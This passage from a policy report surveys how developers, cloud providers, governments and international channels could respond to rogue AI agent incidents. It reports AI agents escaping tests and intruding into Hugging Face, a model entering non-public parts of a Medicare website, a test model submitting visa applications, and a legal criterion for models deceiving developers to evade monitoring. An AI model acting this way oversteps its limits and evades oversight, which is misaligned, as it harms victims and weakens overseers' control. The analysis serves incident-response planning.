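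OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which opened in February 2026, takes applications from a much wider group. Individual security workers can verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. Applicants who want the most permissive models go through further checks. In May, OpenAI added Daybreak, which combines its models, a tool for finding and repairing flaws in code, and products from several security companies. Anthropic also has a verification program for professionals whose legitimate work its safeguards would otherwise block.

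Neither company appears to promise a decision within a fixed time, even for a victim under attack. Hugging Face's admission is the only well-documented emergency case, and it apparently took about a day. But OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to help Hugging Face, and a small-town hospital unknown to OpenAI might wait longer.

Some delay is justified because an attacker could pose as the victim to get a model with fewer safeguards, and might send the application from the victim's email account. The developer would need another way to verify the applicant's identity, such as calling a number it already had or asking the national CERT to vouch for them. Either would be faster if the parties had arranged it beforehand. A hospital could also apply before any incident, or hire a security firm that already has access.

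Applicants abroad face further obstacles. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China or Russia, and the US government can restrict access elsewhere. According to the Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, which forced Anthropic to remove them from public access. Users in the US lost access too, perhaps because a public service can't easily check every user's nationality. At least one of the models seems to have returned by mid-July, since noze lists Fable among those that refused to examine Hugging Face's evidence. A foreign CERT that relies on an American model would therefore be wise to keep an open-weight model ready.

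OpenAI has asked for much more help of this kind in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common within months. OpenAI urges frontier developers to provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, particularly to hospitals, water utilities and others with small budgets. It asks security companies to share tested response plans, and governments to coordinate incident response and widen the trusted access programs. It also wants developers to make agents traceable to whoever runs them, which would have helped both Hugging Face and the German wiki's moderator.

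The letter recommends measuring progress by how many organizations are protected and how quickly defenders contain attacks, which would be more informative than counting members or meetings. But the letter sets no amounts or deadlines and doesn't oblige anyone, including OpenAI, to answer a particular request.

### What a cloud provider can do when someone calls

Cloud and inference providers can often act faster than anyone else because the agent is running on their machines. They have four main options:

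- They can suspend an account, which cuts the customer off from its rented machines or models. Amazon's standard agreement allows this immediately if the customer's use endangers Amazon or a third party. Google's cloud terms normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the rules, although Google can act at once to protect its own services or other customers.
- They can revoke credentials. An agent that reaches its model through a canceled key can't continue unless it has another key or another model.
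- They can isolate a machine by blocking its network connections while leaving it switched on. Investigators often prefer this because switching a machine off erases its memory, which may hold an agent's instructions or stolen passwords.
- They can preserve logs and copies of disks. They have to act early, since many records expire. OpenAI, for example, has normally kept business customers' prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse, so a victim who discovers an intrusion after six weeks may find nothing left.

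The contracts allow providers to do these things but don't oblige them to do so for outsiders. Providers offer more help to their own customers. Amazon, for instance, has a round-the-clock team that helps customers during attacks on their accounts. A victim who isn't a customer usually has to file an abuse report, as they would for spam. Amazon typically forwards the complaint to the customer responsible and may suspend the account if it gets no answer within 24 hours. Giving the customer a chance to respond is fair when someone has hijacked an honest customer's machine, as happened to the Modal customer in July. But if an agent controls the account, it could read the complaint and reply, which might be enough to avoid suspension.

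Getting the logs is even harder. US privacy law generally prevents a provider from giving a customer's stored files to another company without the customer's consent. Police can order the provider to preserve records for 90 days and renew the order once. A victim therefore needs either the customer's consent or help from police who know what to request, preferably before the records expire.

No published agreement appears to bind several cloud or inference providers to act together against the same agent, though they have some experience of working together. GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, scans public code for exposed passwords and keys and automatically notifies the companies that issued them. Those companies can cancel the keys within minutes, without waiting for a request. This resembles the automatic aid that fire departments give each other, although each company decides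 for itself whether to cancel.

In 2023, Amazon, Cloudflare and Google faced record-breaking attacks that flooded websites with traffic through a flaw in HTTP/2, a standard that web browsers use. The companies shared information, warned the makers of affected software, and announced the flaw on the same day in October, about six weeks after the attacks began. That was probably fast enough for attacks that each company could block on its own network in the meantime, but it would be a slow response to an AI agent moving from one provider to the next.

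Social media companies have a more formal emergency procedure. Through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, they share digital fingerprints of videos that attackers film during a killing. They first activated the procedure in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. The companies have agreed on what triggers it, and each uses the shared list of fingerprints to remove the videos from its own service. The comparison has limits because a copied video has a recognizable fingerprint, while an AI agent can rewrite its code and open accounts under new names.

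Suppose an agent is using accounts at three providers. If each provider forwards a complaint to the account holder and waits 24 hours, and the victim finds the accounts one at a time, the response takes three days. The agent could open a fourth account in minutes. The providers could instead agree that when one provider's security team flags a machine at another, the other will isolate it for perhaps two hours while checking the evidence. An innocent customer would lose two hours of service, and isolating the machine would preserve its memory for investigators.

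## What can national authorities and the EU do when an AI incident spreads?

Cloud providers would find it harder to ignore a government's request to disconnect an agent than a stranger's. Authorities can demand information, warn the public and, in some places, order a company to withdraw a model. Many also employ people who help victims of ordinary cyberattacks. But the new laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to report them, and few provide for getting those reports to the people who could help.

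Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test in San Francisco and gets into hospital computers in Ohio, Belgium and Britain. Several authorities might learn of it within days. Whether any of them would send someone to a hospital depends on which law the report falls under and, often, on who files it.

### Ten voluntary practices for US developers

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten practices in five stages:

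- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work.
- **Respond:** collect evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify containment before restarting the agents.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

Much of this concerns the developer's own test environment. For example, the agencies want developers to look for ways an agent could copy its model's parameters or run a model where nobody is watching. Either could be an early step toward spreading across providers. The guidance also calls for policies on when to take a model or test offline, and for executives to be more involved in pausing and restarting projects (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier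 AI systems*). A policy on when to take tests offline might have stopped OpenAI's flagged test in June.

The reporting stage matters most to the three hospitals. Its practices are voluntary, like those in the other seven stages, so a developer that ignored them would not in itself be breaking the law. Reporting is also the last stage, and NSA (2026) similarly expects organizations to recognize, triage and contain an incident "and then report" on it. The stages can overlap, and a sensible developer would call the hospitals as soon as it knew its agent was there. But a developer that followed the list literally would contain the agent and check its own repairs first, while the hospitals kept using passwords the agent had stolen.

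The agencies have left incident severity scores for future work. For now, they advise each developer to set its own criteria and scoring, so two developers could reasonably rate the same escape differently. Officials who received one report marked "severe" and another marked "moderate" would struggle to decide which victim to help first.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of Mitiga, an incident response company, but the complaint is largely fair. The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or test agents. They ask those organizations to open a channel for affected outsiders, but a hospital can use it only if it knows whose agent is in its network, and Hugging Face went a week without knowing that.

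Johnson also reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on small research organizations such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established incident response firms. OpenAI worked with CrowdStrike in July, so the criticism only partly applies to that case. Still, people who study how models behave may not know how to remove an intruder from a hospital's network, and a victim may need both kinds of expertise.

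### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). About a week later, the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this demand to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The government was the affected party in that case, so notifying the government also meant notifying the victim. For the hospital in Ohio to be notified, someone in Washington would have to pass the report on.

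*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Their first official meeting, on October 15, started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the leaders depend mainly on political pressure to enforce their warning. That pressure may work fairly well on frontier developers, which saw in June how quickly export controls could force Anthropic to take two models offline.

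Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is in charge of building a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by a software company, says that Michael was still discussing standard procedures with the companies in mid-November, and that the task force had advised agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report voluntarily for 12 months. The post gives inconsistent dates for the meeting, so its details may be unreliable. If it is broadly right, the administration turned from threats to incentives within about a month.

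The task force's leaders could pass a warning to the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon or CISA. The published plans describe a way to collect reports, but they do not appear to specify who would respond or how quickly.

It is also becoming less clear who in the government would handle a report. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the part of NIST that helped write the key practices, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. This could get an urgent warning to senior officials sooner, but it could also make a developer reluctant to discuss a half-understood failure with CAISSI's technical staff if the developer expected political appointees to hear about it the same day.

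### What CISA and the FBI could do for a victim

In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive puts the FBI in charge of investigating a significant cyberattack and CISA in charge of technical help for victims. Federal law allows CISA to send incident responders to a company that asks, but CISA can decline. The hospital in Ohio could therefore ask for help without knowing that an AI agent was responsible, which is an advantage over any scheme that starts with a developer's report.

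CISA published a playbook for AI incidents in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private companies. About 150 AI specialists from government and industry helped develop it, partly through exercises. The playbook explains what companies should tell CISA about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and how CISA uses and protects that information. CISA can then combine reports from different companies, warn others and bring the right people together. But sharing is voluntary. The playbook also covers only cybersecurity, so it probably wouldn't apply to an agent that made unauthorized payments without breaking into anything.

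The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It is unclear how far the department has got. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, recommended including the AI industry in the ISAC and involving AI companies in updates to CISA's response playbooks (CNAS, 2025). Both ideas make sense, because an ISAC made up only of hospitals, banks and utilities could describe an agent's attacks but might not know anyone who could stop the agent. Even with these changes, the hospital would need someone else to rebuild its servers.

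CISA has fewer people for such work than it once had. It employed about 3,300 people in January 2025 and lost roughly a third of them over the following year. When federal funding lapsed in October 2025, CISA planned to keep only about 900 of its roughly 2,500 staff at work. Total staffing is a crude measure, because most employees would never visit a victim, but it suggests CISA would have little spare capacity if several hospitals asked for help at once. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony before two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026) used recent cyber incidents to urge Congress to "shore up our institutions". Leiserson works on cybersecurity at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit.

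The US government's public response to the AI-enabled attacks of late 2026 was mostly advice. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), an alert from December 5, describes campaigns since at least October against government bodies and other critical organizations around the world. Some attackers used ARTEX, a program that automates much of a break-in. The FBI had published a first overview of it on November 13. The December alert lists traces to look for, such as bursts of network traffic and file names containing "artex", and internet addresses the attackers had used. It advises readers to check the addresses before blocking them, because a cloud provider may have since reassigned them to innocent customers.

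On December 1, CISA also published advice on agentic attacks. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* that many of CISA's longstanding recommendations remained critical. This is useful for hospitals with a security team, but others might have nobody to follow the advice.

The FBI can sometimes remove malicious software from people's computers as well as warn them about it. In January 2025 it announced that it had deleted PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,200 computers in the United States. A French security company had found a way to make the program delete itself, French authorities led the international operation, and American judges approved the warrants. The owners did not have to do anything, and many presumably never knew their computers were infected. A similar operation might remove an AI worm from household devices, at least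 in the United States. But PlugX had a built-in command for deleting itself and received instructions from an address the responders controlled. An AI worm might have neither feature, and the FBI would then need another safe way to remove it from thousands of different machines.

The government has no general power to order a private company to shut down an AI model. It can ask a court to act against particular servers, and the June export controls, imposed under a law written for another purpose, had much the same effect as a shutdown order. But export controls are a poor emergency tool because they restrict who may receive a model, so they would not necessarily stop an agent already running on the developer's own computers.

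The government also still has work to do on coordination. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 14 workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. The report came out in November and covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's plans include updating its general guide to cyber incidents, developing new resources for model developers, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it was not their developer, deployer or user. If NIST clarifies responsibilities only for those three groups, it will leave out the organizations that Parnes is worried about.

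### Reports to California and New York

The US has no federal law on AI incidents, but two large states have written their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation.

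The definition is narrow. It covers a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model's parameters if someone is hurt as a result. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only if OpenAI or the state judged that it met the deception criterion. A developer could argue that either way, and the question could take longer than 15 days to settle.

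California's choice to have AI incidents reported to its Office of Emergency Services is promising because the office also coordinates the state's mutual aid for fires and earthquakes and houses its cybersecurity center. SB 53 requires the office to set up a way to receive reports, including from the public, and to produce an annual anonymized summary from 2027. It does not require the office to send help or warn the victim, but the office may pass reports to other agencies, so it could choose to do more.

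Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The deadline is much shorter than California's, but the office has less experience sending emergency help than the agency that receives California's reports. Another New York department has a team that helps local governments with cyberattacks, but the Act does not activate that team when a report arrives.

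Neither state gives its office the power to order a developer to stop an agent. A report in Sacramento or Albany would matter to the hospital in Ohio only if an official decided to pass it on.

### Two kinds of report in the EU

In the European Union, the developer and the victim report to different authorities. The EU AI Act covers the developer. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, turns this into deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

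- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model's copying of its own.
- 10 days for a death.
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording makes this plausible, because it defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. If an agent entered ten companies and did little damage in any of them, the developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred. The developer could also leave a near-miss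 unreported. Unreleased models raise another difficulty, because the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, while some of the worst behavior in 2026 happened in tests before release.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and to require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the clearest shutdown power over general-purpose AI in any of the Western jurisdictions considered here, but it was designed for models on sale. If the San Francisco developer withdrew its model from the EU market, the escaped agent could still be running on a server in Virginia. The Commission would need the developer to stop the agent too, and a developer that already knew about the agent would presumably act before being ordered to.

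The Belgian hospital reports under another EU law, a cybersecurity directive called NIS2. An organization in a sector the directive covers has 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident to its national CERT or another authority, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. The authority must respond without undue delay, where possible within 24 hours. If the hospital asks, the authority must also give practical advice, and the CERT must provide additional technical support. Belgium could then apply to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve if the incident was too large for it to handle.

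Of these reporting duties, only this one gives the organization that files the report a right to a response. The right belongs to the victim, in this case the hospital, which does not have to know that AI was involved. How much support it gets will depend on the CERT's staff, which vary a lot between member states. A CERT also can't look inside the developer's systems. If the developer has told the AI Office about its agent and the hospital has told the Belgian CERT about an unknown intruder, somebody has to notice that the two reports describe the same incident. The AI Act does not make the AI Office responsible for matching them.

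The United States may soon impose a similar duty on victims. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, tells CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure organizations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA had already missed the legal deadline for the rule when it set a September target (SC Media, 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*), and it then missed that target too. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was awaiting White House review by November 10. CISA has said it wants to use the reports to send help quickly, but a report would not oblige it to send any.

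| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What the recipient must do for the reporter or victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at risk | Nothing specific |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer to New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Nothing specific |
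| CIRCIA, rule not final | Victim to CISA | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | CISA may offer help |
| NIS2 | Victim to its national CERT or authority | 24 hours, then 72 | Respond, and give technical support if asked |

The reporting deadlines for developers would have come too late in July even if every law had applied. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI identified its agents, New York's deadline would have fallen on July 23, the EU code's on July 25 and California's on August 4. Hugging Face knew first that something was wrong, so a victim's report would have been more likely to bring help in time.

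None of the three AI laws requires the developer to tell the victim directly, although the voluntary American practices do ask for this.

### China's emergency plans

China's national emergency plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics as hazards that call for monitoring and prevention, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The paper cites this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. That is plausible, but a place on a long list of hazards is modest evidence of preparation, and it does not show that anyone has trained a team or decided who could disconnect an agent.

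Later in 2025, the national committee on cybersecurity standards issued a more practical guide to emergency response for companies that offer generative AI services to the public. It helps them classify incidents by type and severity and decide what to do first, and it covers preparation, monitoring, handling and the review afterward. But it is a technical guide for a company's own response and does not arrange for companies to lend each other staff. It is also a poor fit for an agent that escapes from an internal test, as OpenAI's did, because it focuses on services offered to the public.

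China's general cybersecurity rules set far shorter reporting deadlines than any Western deadline for AI developers. Since November 2025, operators of critical systems have had one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other network operators have had four. Reports filed this quickly may contain little information, because a company often can't say much about an intrusion an hour after finding it.

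Chinese authorities can offer more help after a report than the AI guide suggests. China's 2017 plan for cybersecurity incidents provides for technical support teams, which the national internet regulator assesses and approves, and encourages security companies to share their expertise. The state also has broad legal and practical power to make a company suspend a service, so China could probably stop an agent on a domestic provider's servers faster than the United States or the EU could. But its orders would not reach copies abroad, including copies of the open-weight models that Chinese companies have released.

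### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom appears to have no general law requiring AI developers to report control incidents. The British hospital would rely on arrangements for ordinary cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, leads the technical response to serious attacks, advises victims and coordinates government help. Victims usually hire a company to do most of the repair work, and the NCSC keeps a list of companies whose incident response it has checked. In the year to August 2025, the NCSC dealt with 204 attacks it considered nationally significant, or about four a week. It therefore has plenty of practice, but would have to drop other work in a large crisis.

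In the UK, operators of essential services already have to report serious disruptions to their regulators within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend the rules to data centers and companies that manage other organizations' computers. It would require a first notice within 24 hours, copied to the NCSC. As in the EU, the hospital or its supplier would report, and the NCSC would have to find the developer.

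Britain also has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its staff understand how agents behave and know people at the developers, so they would be valuable advisers to the NCSC. But it is not a regulator and can't order a company to stop an agent or any other activity. An incident can also start at the institute. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute reported that agents using models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. A government tester needs the same contacts and shutdown plans as a private one, and victims may not know where to complain if the agent belongs to the state.

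As a last resort, UK ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations if existing laws are not enough to deal with an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications. The regulations might order British data centers to disconnect an agent. No government has used these powers, and the regulations could not bind a provider in California.

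### Reporting, shutdown and help by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Duty to report | Lead agency | Power to order a shutdown | Capacity to send help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No general AI duty in force; the rule for critical infrastructure is pending | Super Intelligence Force for AI reports, CISA for technical help, FBI for investigation | No general power; court orders and export controls in some cases | CISA on request, with a reduced staff; FBI operations |
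| California | Developers, under SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | None under SB 53 | State cyber and emergency staff, whom a report does not activate |
| New York | Developers, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | None under the RAISE Act | State cyber team, mainly for local governments |
| European Union | Developers under the AI Act; victims in covered sectors under NIS2 | AI Office for models, national CERTs for cyberattacks | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | National CERTs must support victims who ask; the Reserve can add private firms |
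| China | Network operators, within one to four hours for serious incidents | Cyberspace Administration of China | Broad, within China | Approved technical teams and security companies |
| United Kingdom | Essential services; no general duty for AI developers | NCSC | No general power over AI; emergency regulations as a last resort | NCSC advice and coordination, with private firms doing most repairs |

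## What have countries agreed to do about each other's AI incidents?

A government that wants to stop an AI agent running in another country needs help from that country's government or from the provider. Governments have started to make agreements about AI incidents, most of which provide for notification (one government tells another that something has happened) or consultation (officials compare what they know). Assistance would mean lending response capacity, as the IAEA's nuclear treaty provides. For AI incidents, the nearest equivalents are two older networks that police use to preserve electronic evidence for each other.

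### The channel between the United States and China

In New York on September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng what he called a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping at the White House four days later. China's state news agency, Xinhua, at first mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI", according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal did not cover US export controls on chips. Leaving them out probably made the proposal easier to accept, because the two governments could agree to warn each other about accidents without settling one of their main disputes over AI.

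After the summit, the US and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

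*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article by three members of the Institute for Security and Technology, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. It came out on September 25, just as the governments were announcing the channel. The description still holds in a narrower sense, because promising to set up a channel is much less than agreeing on how to use it. The article's full title adds that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". This is sensible advice, since officials who had never spoken before an emergency would have to find out who had authority on the other side while deciding whether to believe them.

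Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a similar lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea and in the air since 1998. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. An incident channel could be kept narrow more easily than some alternatives. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Bessent had earlier spoken of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol would probably require both countries to restrict what their companies release, whereas an incident channel would not.

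Progress after September was slow, at least in public. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on November 10, again described the direct alert channel and said the two countries would share methods for testing models. A week after the speech, Mercer's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

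Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more definite understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Neither leader appears to have announced any progress on the incident channel. It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November session. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

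Trump and Xi were far apart in public, as the title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests. The channel could survive that disagreement because the two governments can warn each other without accepting global rules. But each can share only what it knows, and the US government still relies largely on voluntary reports from developers.

### Who would call whom, and when?

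Under Bessent's plan, as Mercer describes it, the US and China would each quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Suppose that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Shanghai instead of Hugging Face. The US government could not have notified China until OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, a week after the attack ended, but the victim would have known about the intrusion much sooner. The channel would therefore be more useful if Beijing could also ask whether an American company was responsible. Someone in Washington would then have to get the developers to check their tests, possibly over a weekend.

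Beijing would also have to believe the answer. The intruder might really be a company's test and not a military operation, but an attacker would say the same. Mercer cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. The agent's logs might settle the matter, but sharing them would give a rival government details of the developer's model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder progress.

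In the spring of 2026, American forces came close to intercepting a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, drawing on a chatbot's claim, wrongly suggested that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). A notification channel would not have helped, because the officials who would have sent the warning believed the report, but a call asking Beijing about the ship might have. American and Chinese experts have proposed a military hotline so that neither side mistakes an AI accident for a deliberate attack. As of September, neither government had publicly endorsed it.

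A warning would be most valuable if an American company's agent had copied itself to servers in China, because Chinese authorities could disconnect it there and the American developer could not. If a Chinese company's agent reached American servers, the US government would probably have to persuade the cloud provider to disconnect it.

Earlier hotlines have worked best when officials also used them outside emergencies. Washington and Moscow opened a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and their leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. A 1987 agreement added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange routine notices, such as those for missile launches, around the clock. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) considers the centers a possible model for AI incidents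 if the United States and China avoid the centers' limitations. The United States and Russia extended the system to cyber incidents in 2013, and in 2016 the US used it to complain about Russian interference in its election, but this did not settle the dispute. The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defense ministries since 2008, but China has sometimes refused contact when relations were bad. It suspended maritime talks with the US in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. An AI channel could fail the same way during a political crisis, even with good equipment and clear procedures.

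### Britain, Canada and the network of AI institutes

Friendly governments have less reason to refuse a call, but their AI agreements mostly concern research and testing. Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on October 13, 2026. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work:

- **Standards:** the two countries will develop compatible security standards for AI.
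- **Information:** they will share more about AI security, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.
- **Technical work:** they will regularly compare what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The partnership is a form of consultation, not emergency response, because the announcement sets no deadline for warning the other country and offers no responders. It could still make an emergency easier to handle. A Canadian tester who had worked at Britain's AI Security Institute would know whom to call there about a strange agent and might understand its test records. But the two governments have so far agreed only to explore staff exchanges.

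The international network of government AI institutes does similar work among more countries. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They run joint tests and compare the results, partly to learn why two institutes testing the same model can get different results. One exercise in 2025 tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

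The network's members work together on testing, so its specialists could advise a CERT but probably could not repair a victim's systems. The network also could not be relied on to reach China, where many leading open-weight models come from, because China was not a founding member.

None of these arrangements covers a recent case in Australia. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any individual's records. Australia belongs to both the Five Eyes and the network of institutes, so its officials had many American contacts. But the first warning in such a case has to come from the developer or the website's owner, and the institutes' work comparing test methods does not oblige either to give one.

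### Contact points at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations

In 2023, under the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code encourages companies to report incidents and share information about them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, collects the companies' descriptions of how they follow it. The OECD also tracks AI incidents through news stories, so it records them only after journalists have reported them. In 2025 it published a common format for reporting incidents, which would make it easier for two governments using it to tell that they were looking at the same incident.

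The UN's two main AI bodies were also designed for consultation, not for responding to incidents. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarizes the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and governments discuss policy at an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Older arrangements for cyber incidents give governments more practical contacts. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory in which governments name diplomatic and technical contacts for serious cyber incidents, and it periodically checks whether those contacts reply. More than 100 countries have joined. If an unidentified AI agent attacked a ministry in Kenya from servers abroad, Kenyan officials could use the directory to look for the right person in the government of the country hosting the servers. That person would still have to find the provider and the developer.

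Police in different countries help each other through round-the-clock networks. The G7's predecessor, the G8, created one in the late 1990s, and many other countries have since joined. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty with around 80 parties, requires each party to maintain a 24-hour contact point. These contact points can give technical advice and arrange for a provider to preserve data. For example, British police could ask their Japanese counterparts to have the logs of a server in Tokyo saved before the provider deleted them.

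The police networks exist for criminal investigations, but a control incident may not count as a crime, because hacking laws usually require intent and nobody may have intended what the agent did. The victim can still report an ordinary break-in, as Hugging Face did. A larger problem is that preserving an agent's records does not stop the agent. China is also outside the Budapest Convention, although it has signed a newer UN cybercrime convention that would create a separate network after 40 countries ratify it.

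| Arrangement | Type | What one government can expect from another |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Notification | A warning of a serious incident, once the channel works |
| US–China AI dialogue | Consultation | Talks on risks and testing |
| US–China military memorandum | Consultation | Contact between the armed forces in a crisis, once both have signed |
| UK–Canada partnership | Consultation | Information, shared standards, perhaps visiting staff |
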